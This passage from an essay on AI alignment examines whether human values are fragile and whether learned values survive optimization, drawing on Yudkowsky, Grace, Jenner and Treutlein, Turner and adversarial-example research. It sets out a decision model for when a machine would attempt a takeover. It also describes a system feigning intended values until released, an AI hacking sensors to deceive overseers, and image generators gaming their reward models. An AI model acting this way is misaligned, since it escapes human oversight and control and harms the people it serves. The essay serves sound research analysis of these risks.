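In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another commenter replied that such lives vary more than they appear to. But if Hanson is even partly right, the essay's main example of a value everyone needs is one that some people hold much more strongly than others.

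### Are people fragile to one another?

Carlsmith takes up this problem in the essay *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends would endorse a future of blissful experiences repeated forever, or of experience machines with no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, these futures would be disasters, and friends who still endorsed them after careful reflection would be much like paperclip maximizers.

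The general argument for fragility, which Carlsmith traces to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, sets no obvious limit on how small a difference in values can matter. Two utilitarians might agree about almost everything but differ slightly about the best kind of pleasure. If each filled a galaxy with the kind they preferred, each might consider the other's galaxy wasted. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people should trust nobody but themselves, and perhaps not even their future selves, whose values may have shifted slightly.

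Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. One possible explanation is that people would agree after enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The alternative is that value is less fragile than the general argument implies. If so, whatever keeps people tolerable to one another might also apply to some machines, particularly those that learn from people. Ordinary experience doesn't settle the question, because nobody has ever had the power to rearrange a galaxy.

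Some differences in values are harmless. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist loses nothing in a future that other people control, as long as they keep one. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer.

One proposal for making values less fragile is to include respect for other people's autonomy. An agent that wants others to run their own part of the world doesn't need an exact copy of their values, because they can apply those values themselves. How much it leaves them depends on how the value it sees in resources grows with the amount. Suppose a machine gives 99% of the weight to its own project and 1% to what people make of their share. If each doubling of resources is worth the same to it, it leaves people 1% of everything, which is vast on a cosmic scale. If each additional unit is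 worth the same, it keeps everything for its own project.

A strict rule against interference would avoid that calculation, but "interference" is also a concept that a machine might learn slightly wrong. It might change what people want and still classify its actions as respecting their autonomy. The proposal probably leaves more room for error, since people remain around to object and correct mistakes, but the machine would still need a good enough concept of interference.

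### Fragility and takeover

Value fragility is a claim about what a future would be worth if a machine with the wrong values controlled it, not about whether a machine would try to take control. Yudkowsky's wider picture also requires that power-seeking be, as Carlsmith describes it, ubiquitous among clever enough agents, and that something optimize the future intensely. Reflection on values must also be open-ended, so that a machine's thinking about ethics isn't pulled back towards human conclusions.

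Suppose a machine values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and leaving people in charge at H. If it has no objection to the methods, attempting a takeover is the better choice when the chance of success is greater than H. A machine that would get 99% of what it wants under human control (H = 0.99) needs a better than 99% chance, but at H = 0.05 it will try at any chance above 5%.

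Fragility therefore does little to explain why a machine would attempt a takeover that is almost certain to succeed. Even a machine that was very happy with human rule might act to gain the last 1%, and so might a benevolent one, unless it objected to taking power as such. Fragility matters more when success is doubtful, because the choice then depends on how much the machine values the human future. If an optimized human civilization is as worthless to the machine as paperclips are to us, H is close to zero and the machine has little to lose by trying.

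Several things could raise H or discourage an attempt. The machine might have aims that a small amount of resources would satisfy, or care mostly about finishing today's task. It might dislike the lying or violence that a takeover would require. People could also credibly promise it a reasonable share. Each of these can fail, but together they mean that slightly wrong values are far from enough to show that a machine will seize power.

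### Is the best future a narrow target?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask a related question that doesn't assume a machine takes over. If humanity survives and grows rich, will the future be nearly as good as it could have been? They conclude that only a narrow range of futures comes close.

Their scale sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means roughly the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. They define the scores by gambles, so getting a mostly great future for certain must be better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. This is a demanding test, though they admit it isn't obvious that their "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth and beyond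 would fail it.

They then list ways in which it might. Its people might be happy but far too few, or might treat huge numbers of conscious digital beings as property. They might design their descendants for pleasure when friendship and knowledge also matter, or for friendship and knowledge as well when only pleasure matters. The inhabitants could approve of all of this. On many moral views, the world already contains flaws on this scale, and people who lived among past wrongs, including some of the victims, often failed to recognize them as wrongs.

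To show how one flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. By my calculation, only about 1.5% of futures reach 0.24, half the 99.9th-percentile score. This model extends the deletion model to more goods and depends on the same assumption that their values are multiplied together.

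The number of factors matters just as much. With one factor the average score is 0.5, and with 66 it is about 10^−20. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply on an online forum, notes that hundreds of factors could produce averages that small, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving to see it. Its main criticism is that the factors can't go below zero, though people could easily create a future worse than nothing. This seems fair, and it means some errors are worse than the model allows.

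Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't rely on multiplication. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a perfect civilization confined to the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To come close to the best possible future, a civilization would have to use nearly all of them in very nearly the best way.

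"No Easy Eutopia" argues that most views on which value has an upper limit are no easier to satisfy than other views, even though they look easier. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again roughly proportional to the resources used. If the limit applies to humanity's own contribution, and the view counts good and bad things separately, one star system's worth of misery among all the reachable stars can be enough to spoil the future. To be easygoing, a view has to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then a future with a million galaxies of good things, a million of equally bad things and a single common-sense utopia would count as mostly great, because the good and bad galaxies cancel out. The paper treats this as hard to believe.

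Their conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future can score 0.00001 on this scale and still be full of joy, freedom and discovery. Yudkowsky's examples of the repeated experience and the unconscious discoverers, by contrast, are supposed to be worth almost nothing in absolute terms. So evidence that the best futures are rare doesn't support the claim that slightly wrong values lead to paperclips.

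People may still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel, makes the comparison with powered flight: very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. MacAskill is still not very hopeful. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures.

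## Does the learning of faces show that value is not fragile?

Fourteen years before Grace compared learning values with learning faces, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* discussed a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for making superintelligent machines love people. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more complex ones as their basic emotional values, so that a machine's reward rose when people were happy and fell when they were not. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognize human expressions better than people do, and tiny pictures would certainly not fool them.

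Yudkowsky answers with a story about the US Army, which he says may or may not be true. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of them. When they tested it on the other half, it got every one right. The Pentagon then tried it on other photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Their test didn't reveal the mistake because the test photographs came from the same cloudy and sunny days.

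He then counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept, in his sense, sorts every possible image into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. For images of two pixels by two, there are only 16 possible images and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them. If someone labels ten of the 16, 64 of those ways still fit every label, and each unlabeled image is a "yes" in half of them and a "no" in the other half. To choose among them, a learner needs some built-in preference for certain generalizations over others, called inductive bias, and this preference may not match the user's. A few photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fit a concept of "smile" that includes molecular smiley faces just as well as one that excludes them.

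The count is correct, but it applies to cats as much as to smiles, and machines have learned to recognize cats from a tiny fraction of the examples that the count seems to require. The inductive bias of neural networks has turned out to suit photographs fairly well.

Yudkowsky's better argument concerns borderline cases. Hibbard can tell that a molecular smiley face doesn't count as a smile, but only because he knows what he wants his machine to do. Someone sorting works of art, though, would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile. New technology also creates cases that older examples don't cover. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support led to a long legal fight. A machine could study any number of pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks without learning whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her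 condition, so whoever labeled the pictures would have had no reason to think about it.

Finally, he supposes that Hibbard succeeds, and the machine learns exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call a smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it wires a human face into a permanent smile and starts making copies. This machine has learned its concept perfectly, but Hibbard chose the wrong target. In 2004 Hibbard revised the proposal so that expressions of human agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. Hibbard was right that machines would become very good at recognizing faces, but that doesn't fix a badly chosen target.

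### Faces and helicopters

By 2020 machines could do many things that nobody knew how to write down as rules. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, present an interview with Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They summarize his view by asking why, if AI systems can recognize faces and fly helicopters, they shouldn't be able to understand human preferences.

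In the interview, Garfinkel describes a robot that cleans houses. If a programmer rewards it for removing dust, it will throw out valuable objects because they are dusty and rip open sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. Adding a rule about what to throw away won't help much, since nobody can write a line of code that captures which objects people want to keep. The Outcome Pump has the same problem, but Garfinkel draws a different lesson from the robot. Nobody would want it in the house, so a useful one has to wait for methods that learn what people want, either from their feedback or by watching them clean. Slow progress in giving machines acceptable goals would then also slow progress in making them capable, so the two would keep pace.

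He admits that this might fail in work that people find hard to judge. A city-planning system could seem to do roughly what a human planner does, but differ in ways nobody notices until they have caused harm.

Garfinkel also distrusts arguments that count possibilities. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one combination has them all shut, but it would be silly to predict that engineers will build aeroplanes with open windows. Even if most possible goals are dangerous, he argues, it doesn't follow that engineers will probably build a machine with a dangerous one. The same reply works against counting concepts, because what matters is which concepts training tends to find. Garfinkel, who says he is no expert on this, suggests that training tends to find something close to what people want, because it adjusts a network's parameters in small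 steps, and a small adjustment rarely produces radically different behaviour.

Garfinkel expected that a system in surroundings unlike its training would mostly become foolish or random, as a program trained on English sentences would if given half a sentence in Spanish. People can usually notice that sort of failure. He also mentioned a newer worry, which he said he didn't fully understand, that a more advanced system would stay competent in the new surroundings but turn out to be pursuing a different goal.

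### The missing nose

Grace aimed her version, in August 2022, at value fragility itself. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Yudkowsky's examples show that a future can lose its worth if someone removes a whole component of human values, such as boredom.
2. Faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face at all.
3. Trained image generators don't leave out noses.
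4. Forgetting the nose is the mistake of a child drawing a face from memory, and forgetting boredom is the mistake of a person writing down human values from memory.
5. A machine that learns values from many examples should therefore end up with values that differ from ours by some small distance, which she calls d.
6. People's values also differ from one another, so d doesn't have to be zero.

Her evidence for the third step is a website, This Person Does Not Exist, that shows a new computer-generated face on each visit. She includes eight of its faces, not specially chosen, and says that almost none on the site have blatantly odd anatomy, though she once saw someone whose face was neon green goo.

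The fourth step seems right. Grace guesses that in 2009 the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and that people remembered the conclusion without revisiting it once deep learning arrived. This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who had discussed learning from labeled examples at length five months before *Value is Fragile*. But *Value is Fragile* does argue by removing whole components of value, and there is no obvious reason why a trained system would leave out a whole component.

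The sixth step treats human values as a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents of how the reflection went. Grace argues that if a machine's values fell inside this region, giving the machine control of the long-run future would be no worse in expectation than giving other people control. She sees a larger region around this one, containing values whose holders can be kept in line by incentives. Particularly evil people, for example, mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest. She expects the larger region to shrink for creatures as capable as advanced AI, but not to disappear.

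She also gives reasons to think that d could be very small. If people learn their own values largely from examples, then the differences between people arise in much the same way as a machine's errors would, and engineers could make the machine's learning more accurate than a child's by supplying more data. Grace finds it hard even to describe a slight error that would be catastrophic. A machine might have a slightly different concept of justice, or give satisfaction a little too much weight against joy. Or it might notice how little people do to change the world, conclude that they like it as it is, and crush any attempt to improve it. (Of these, only the last sounds like a disaster, and it isn't obviously slight.)

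Grace gives two caveats. The first is that a function learned from a finite number of examples won't fit the true one exactly. The second is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until people release it. Such a system's real goal could be almost anything, so d would probably be far too large. Grace argues only that d may well be very small if engineers avoid this outcome, not that the outcome is unlikely. Her argument from faces doesn't address this risk, because an image generator has nothing to gain by pretending.

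### One failure in a million

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed the post in a conversation that a third person recorded. Erdil thought the comparison with faces was weak, though he was not a pessimist. He said he worried less than Grace did, and in 2025 he co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

Erdil said it was unsurprising that the generated faces have noses, because the generator is doing exactly the task it was trained to do. He asked whether anyone would trust its understanding of faces enough to connect it to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, and thought the answer was clearly no. Nate Soares had a similar objection in mind when he asked to see the maximally facelike image.

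Erdil's other objection applies even without a powerful optimizer. He guessed that a million faces from the website would include one or two that looked very unrealistic. These faces harm nobody, and engineers can use them to improve the model. But if a single mistake can do enormous harm, we can't infer much from a good average record about how much harm to expect.

To see how much the stakes matter, suppose a system fails once per million outputs on average, and each failure is independent of the others:

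| Outputs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |

Ruining only five pictures in five million is very good engineering, but the same failure rate can be unacceptable for irreversible decisions. If a failure does a thousand times as much harm as a success does good, failures cancel only 0.1% of the gains. If it does a billion times as much, the expected harm is a thousand times the expected gain.

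Testing can't easily rule such failures out. A system needs a failure rate below about two in a billion to have a 99% chance of making five million decisions without a failure. Testers would need roughly 1.5 billion trials without a failure to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, and the trials would have to resemble the real decisions.

People make bad decisions far more often than once in a million. Societies survive this because most of the mistakes are small and different people make different ones. A machine that failed once in a million decisions would be a great improvement in most jobs. But that rate becomes alarming when one failure can do irreparable damage, or when thousands of copies of the machine make the same mistake on the same day.

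Erdil credited the distinction between high and low stakes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who discusses it in *low stakes alignment*. Stakes are low when a machine's decisions can have a large effect only in large numbers. People can then keep collecting data and retraining the machine while it works. If its surroundings change, it will make some bad decisions before the retraining catches up, but they won't be catastrophic. The remaining problem is mostly to find a reward that favours the right behaviour. Stakes are high when a few decisions could be disastrous, for instance because a machine could seize resources before anyone had time to react. Christiano doesn't expect the low-stakes assumption to hold in practice, but makes it so that he can study an easier problem first.

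Drawing faces is about as low-stakes as a task can be, so success at it is weak evidence about tasks where people might not recover from the first serious mistake. Low stakes also aren't enough for safety. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Even then, the world can gradually deteriorate if people can't understand what an AI is doing.

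### Judging a face and judging a future

Fernandez liked the part of the post about values best, but in talking to Erdil he noticed a difference between the two tasks that both of them thought important. People judge pictures of faces almost flawlessly, so it is very hard to make a picture that looks to them like a human face but isn't one. People are much worse at judging actions in the world. Fernandez's example is the task of making sure that a diamond is still in a room, which can look successful in many situations when it isn't. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a recording playing on the security monitor, the guard will report that the diamond is still there.

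This weakens the claim that d shrinks with more data. More examples can bring a machine's judgements arbitrarily close to the human judgements it learns from, but they won't correct mistakes that people share. If guards consistently approve of the recording, more examples will only increase the machine's confidence that the recording is fine. Such mistakes hardly matter with faces, because a picture that everyone takes for a face is, for practical purposes, a picture of a face.

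Erdil also disliked describing the difference between two sets of values with a single number. He said that any two sets that differ materially will differ a lot about some possible world. Fernandez suggested a measure all the same. If you could arrange the entire universe as you liked, and a being with other values then arranged it instead, the distance between you would be how much worse the second universe was by your values. Both men expected this distance to be very large even between the two of them.

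That doesn't refute Grace, who claims only that a machine with values in the human range would be no worse than other people. It does make "small" ambiguous, since small differences in everyday behaviour don't show that d is small in Fernandez's sense.

### Small errors and narrow ones

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) concede that learned values do little harm if they are at most slightly wrong in every possible state. But they expect learned values to be close to perfect in situations that people understand easily and completely wrong in some others.

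Their main example is an AI that hacks all the sensors people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. Simple training on human feedback could produce a reward function that is right about nearly all normal situations but also scores this one highly. Jenner and Treutlein argue that even if a machine learned exactly how people would compare any two outcomes, its answers would not be safe to optimize, because people can only judge outcomes by how they look. They therefore don't regard the finite number of examples as the central problem. One commenter remained more worried about having too few examples, and was told that this failure is at least easier to notice, because the machine visibly does things people dislike.

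Jenner and Treutlein say that face generators show only that machines can produce more of something that already exists. Engineers have huge numbers of photographs of faces, but no examples of superhuman performance, such as a successful plan to prevent all disease. A machine meant to achieve that has to go beyond its examples, most obviously by searching for whatever scores highest. This seems a fair reply where people want superhuman results. But much useful work needs only what competent people already do, done faster or more cheaply, and the comparison with faces is much stronger there.

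The sensor example also shows a gap in the argument that because people differ, d need not be zero. People's values vary widely in some respects and hardly at all in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's idea of a good life puts between 30% and 70% of the weight on joy and the rest on satisfaction. A machine that puts 40% on joy is ten points from the middle and well inside the human range. Another machine is exactly in the middle except that it puts 1% of the weight on sensor readings, whether or not they are true. It is much closer to the average person but outside the human range, because nobody values a false reading for its own sake. If false readings are easy to produce in unlimited quantities, that 1% can determine everything the machine does, as the stray term did in the earlier example with x, y and z.

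None of this shows that training would produce such an error. People could include known cases of tampering in the training examples and label them as bad. A learner that understands the world well might then extend that label to kinds of tampering nobody had thought of. Modern systems generalize well enough to make this a reasonable hope.

So Grace has refuted one step in the old argument. A future without boredom would be worthless, but that is no reason to expect a trained machine to leave boredom out. Anyone who predicts disaster from learned values has to name an error that training might plausibly leave in. Jenner and Treutlein do name one, and the faces can't show that d is small in their case. Anybody can see whether a generated face has a nose, but if every sensor has been successfully deceived, people can't see that anything is wrong.

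## What happens when a learned concept is pushed to its maximum?

In a tweet quoted in the comments on Grace's post, Nate Soares answered the argument from faces with "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he agreed that AIs can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask one for the most facelike thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

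One commenter thought this request was confused. A face generator turns a list of random numbers, called latents, into a picture. The latents come from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most likely list is all zeros, and anyone can run the generator on it. The commenter posted the picture that a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA produces from that list and described it as a perfectly normal human face. Another commenter replied that someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most likely one, and that a machine that optimizes chooses in the same way. The most likely essay, they added, would be a single word, or one word repeated over and over.

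The thread had treated three different operations as one. Sampling, which is what a generator normally does, draws a typical output. Mode-finding searches for the single most probable output. Score maximization searches for the output that a classifier scores highest. These operations can give completely different answers even when every model is perfect.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. Sampling gives a jumbled record with about 60 heads. Mode-finding gives 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result on every toss. Now suppose a classifier scores records by how likely they are to have come from this coin rather than a second coin, which lands heads 70% of the time. Each tail is slight evidence for the 60% coin, so score maximization gives 100 tails.

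| Record of 100 tosses | Probability with the 60% coin | Odds that it came from the 60% coin and not the 70% coin |
|---|---|---|
| One particular jumble with 60 heads | 6 × 10^−30 | about 10 to 1 |
| 100 heads | 7 × 10^−23 | about 1 to 5 million |
| 100 tails | 2 × 10^−40 | about 3 trillion to 1 |

A sequence of 100 heads is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are about 10^28 sequences with 60 heads, so in practice nobody ever sees 100 heads. The sequence with the best score, 100 tails, is the least probable one the coin can produce. The classifier is still correct, because 100 tails would be even less likely with the other coin.

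What counts as "maximally facelike" depends on what the classifier learned to distinguish faces from. If it learned to separate faces from cars, the image it scores highest may be whatever looks least like a car. In a generative adversarial network, if the generator's pictures ever became indistinguishable from real photographs, the best possible discriminator would score every picture at exactly one half, so no picture would be maximally facelike.

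### The most probable face

The all-zeros face is a real result about mode-finding, but it comes from the most probable latents, which need not give the most probable picture. StyleGAN uses 512 latents. A typical list of them lies about 22.6 units from the centre (the square root of 512), and the all-zeros list, which is the centre, is about 10^111 times as probable per unit of volume. But a generator can spread a small region of latents over many different pictures, so that each gets very little probability, or map a large region to nearly identical pictures. A third commenter pointed this out, expected the most probable picture to look normal too, and suggested that somebody check.

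In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) ran a similar check on a different kind of generator, the diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, usually adding some fresh randomness at each step. They derived an equation for reaching the most probable clean picture from a given noisy one, but solving it for real images would take far too much computation, so they used an approximation that amounts to ordinary denoising without the fresh randomness. The approximation is exact only for data that follow a bell curve, so the pictures it finds may not be the most probable of all, but they are almost always more probable than ordinary samples.

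These pictures don't look like photographs. The method produces blanks when it starts from very noisy pictures, cartoon drawings when it starts from moderately noisy ones, and blurry images when it starts from slightly noisy ones. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raises the model's estimate of its probability. On FFHQ-256, a collection of face photographs, Karczewski and colleagues found a 97% correlation between this estimate and how much information a picture contains, with plainer pictures rated more probable.

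The coin example helps to explain this. A sharp photograph contains thousands of small details, such as the position of each hair, and each could easily have been different. A smooth blur has far fewer, just as 100 heads has no particular mix of heads and tails to match. So the third commenter's guess looks wrong for diffusion models, and pictures have a counterpart to the one-word essay. This gives Soares little support, though, because his challenge was about scores, and nobody would call a blank the most facelike image.

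### Climbing a classifier's score

The usual way to find an image with a very high score is gradient ascent:

1. Start with any image, such as random static or a photograph of a cat.
2. Run the classifier on it and note the score for the target category, here "face".
3. Work backwards through the network to calculate, for each pixel, how much the score would rise if that pixel were slightly brighter. These numbers are the gradient.
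4. Brighten the pixels with positive numbers a little and darken those with negative numbers.
5. Repeat with the new image until the score stops rising.

Training a classifier uses almost the same calculation as gradient ascent, but it adjusts the network's internal numbers instead of the image.

An invented example shows why the method is so effective. A classifier scores a greyscale image 256 pixels square, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Brightening some of the 65,536 pixels raises the score and brightening the others lowers it, in each case by 0.02 per unit of brightness. The image starts at a score of −5, which the classifier converts into a 0.7% probability of a face. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, which is too little for most people to notice, adds 65,536 × 0.02 × 0.01, or about 13, and the probability of a face becomes 99.97%. If changes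 of the same size go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.05.

The directed change is 256 times as effective as the random one. A classifier can therefore do extremely well on ordinary photographs, where small disturbances are more or less random, and still fail badly when something searches for its errors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause such an error.

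Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from nothing recognizable. They used gradient ascent and an evolutionary method, which randomly changes a population of images and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For a network that classified handwritten digits, the evolved images looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the network labeled them as digits with 99.99% confidence. For a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, evolving regular patterns gave a median confidence of about 88%. Some of these patterns hinted at the category, such as yellow and black stripes for a school bus, but no person would have called them photographs of the real thing.

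They then retrained the networks with the fooling images labeled as a separate category. This helped a good deal for networks trained on photographs, where median confidence in newly evolved images fell to about 12%. It barely helped for networks trained on digits. Even after many rounds of retraining, evolution still produced new images that the latest network classified as digits.

In 2015, Soares would have been right about nearly any image classifier. These networks had learned to separate categories of real photographs, but their training didn't establish how to classify the far more numerous images that don't look like anything.

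### Classifiers that are harder to fool

The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training photograph, the engineers use gradient ascent to find the small change that most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier to label the altered photograph correctly. They repeat this throughout training, so the attacks improve along with the classifier. The classifier can no longer rely on thousands of faint clues that a small change would reverse, and has to use larger features such as shapes.

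*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras, Tran and colleagues, 2019) started with a blurry random image that had roughly the average colours of a category, then used gradient ascent to raise the category's score on a classifier of this kind, with a limit on how far the image could move from its starting point. People can recognize the results as dogs, birds and other objects. The images reached 259 on the inception score, a common measure of generated images, against 233 for BigGAN, then a leading generator. This comparison favours the method, because the inception score itself comes from a classifier and rewards images that a classifier places confidently in one category.

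So the image that scores highest can look like what the score is supposed to measure. The difference came from adversarial training, since the search was much the same as before. However, this training usually makes a classifier noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs.

The result also depends on how the search moves. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, without further training. Ordinary gradient ascent on CLIP's score produces patterns that look like noise. Fort and Whitaker instead built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers together, which produced recognizable pictures that matched their captions. The noisy patterns still exist and score well, but this search tends not to reach them.

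A classifier may not be robust even if changing images to raise its score produces sensible pictures. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that processes an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers, so that fooling one layer isn't enough. Simple gradient attacks on it produced changes that people could recognize as the target category. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, it kept about 48% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, without any adversarial training. A few months later, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and colleagues (2024) found that the design had made the classifier's gradients misleading, so the attacks had searched in poor directions. Attacks adapted to the design reduced its accuracy from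 about 48% to 1%.

The best defences that have survived such scrutiny are still well below estimated human accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer, Parasyris and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten categories that ordinary classifiers label almost perfectly when there is no attack. The paper predicts that larger models and more data would raise this to about 90% at best. It estimates that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer shows the original object. The remaining gap of about 16 points exists even with a strict limit on how far each pixel may change, and nobody would impose such a limit on a superhuman planner.

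These experiments don't support either slogan in the thread. The image that an ordinary classifier scores highest for a category usually looks nothing like that category, but a robust classifier's highest-scoring image can look a lot like it. Nobody optimized a score to find the normal face at the centre of StyleGAN's latent space, so that face doesn't show that learned concepts survive optimization.

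### Steering a generator with a score

Engineers now commonly make pictures by taking a generator, which supplies typical images, and steering it towards images that a classifier scores highly. Hardly anyone still maximizes the classifier's score alone. In a simple version of steering, the probability of producing an image is proportional to p × c^w, where p is the generator's ordinary probability for the image, c is the image's score between 0 and 1, and w is the strength of the steering. At w = 0 the generator samples as usual, and as w grows the process approaches score maximization. The Outcome Pump followed nearly the same rule, with its prior in place of p and its chance of acceptance in place of c^w.

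Suppose a normal face scores 0.9, and a weird pattern that is a trillion times less probable scores 0.9999. At w = 10, steering multiplies the pattern's odds relative to the face by only about 2.9, so it will almost never appear. The two become equally likely at about w = 262, and above that the pattern is more likely.

One commenter who defended Grace's comparison wanted machines to plan in this way, combining a model of how the world usually goes with a score for how good the results are, much as an image generator combines a model of typical pictures with a caption. The critic who had brought up the essay replied that this method gets its safety from staying close to what is typical. It works for faces because faces are common in the generator's training data. If engineers trained a generator on every kind of image except faces and steered it with a face classifier, the critic predicted,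 they would struggle to get anything but nightmarish images. The best futures may be as unfamiliar to a planner as faces would be to that generator.

This seems right about a future unlike anything people have seen, but many valuable plans are less exotic. A cure for a disease might come from a new combination of ordinary laboratory steps, which a planner that stayed close to ordinary steps could still find.

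Engineers can also build the steering into the generator by training it on the score, and several groups have documented the effects of taking this training too far. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to draw a given number of animals, using a model that can describe pictures to score the results. The generator eventually produced images with lettering that loosely resembled the right number, and the scoring model responded to the lettering as if the animals were there. When the researchers rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, the generator ended up producing noise.

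*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied similar training to a newer image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator's accuracy on a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, in the right numbers and places, rose from 63% to 95%. The pictures stayed varied and attractive when training included a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, training for correct objects or lettering lowered picture quality, and training on a model of human taste made the pictures much too similar to one another. So a generator can gain a lot from training on a flawed score if it is kept close to the original model.

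### Do agents maximize their own concepts?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the thread that Soares was wrong about what it means to value something. He doubted that anyone would find even one agent that makes decisions by pushing its own concepts to their maximum. He pointed out that people want friends, but the friend they want most isn't whatever would trigger their friend-detector most strongly.

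One commenter suspected that an image optimized for a person's own face detection would look eerie too. Something close to this has been tried with monkeys. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao, Schade and colleagues (2019) evolved images to make single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire as fast as possible. The resulting images made the neurons fire faster than large numbers of natural photographs did. Some looked vaguely like faces or animals, but none would pass for a photograph. Monkeys still recognize faces well, so a concept can work even if its maximum is strange, provided nothing in the animal's life optimizes for that maximum.

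Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on decisions. Someone who values candy might reach for candy on seeing it, plan a trip to the shop when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating, they would still value candy in the ordinary sense and buy about as much of it. Nothing in their head gives every possible future a candy score, so Turner says there is nothing to maximize.

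Turner's main example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care either about working hard or about doing things she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement, then as he grows cleverer he has a reason to look for plans that fool her, and she is safe only if her judgement is right about every plan he can think of. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to look for such plans, because fooling her gets no work done. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner concludes that engineers should stop looking for a scoring method that nothing can exploit, which he considers extremely hard to build and unnecessary.

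An agent can also make mistakes about its own values. Turner argues that a clever agent will foresee some of these mistakes. If a machine wants diamonds and predicts that a line of thought would trick it into making none, it has a reason to drop that line of thought. He compares it to a kind man who becomes abusive in one particular holiday home. If the man knows this and isn't already there, he will stay away. But a man who hadn't noticed the pattern would have no reason to avoid the house, so the argument only covers mistakes the agent can predict.

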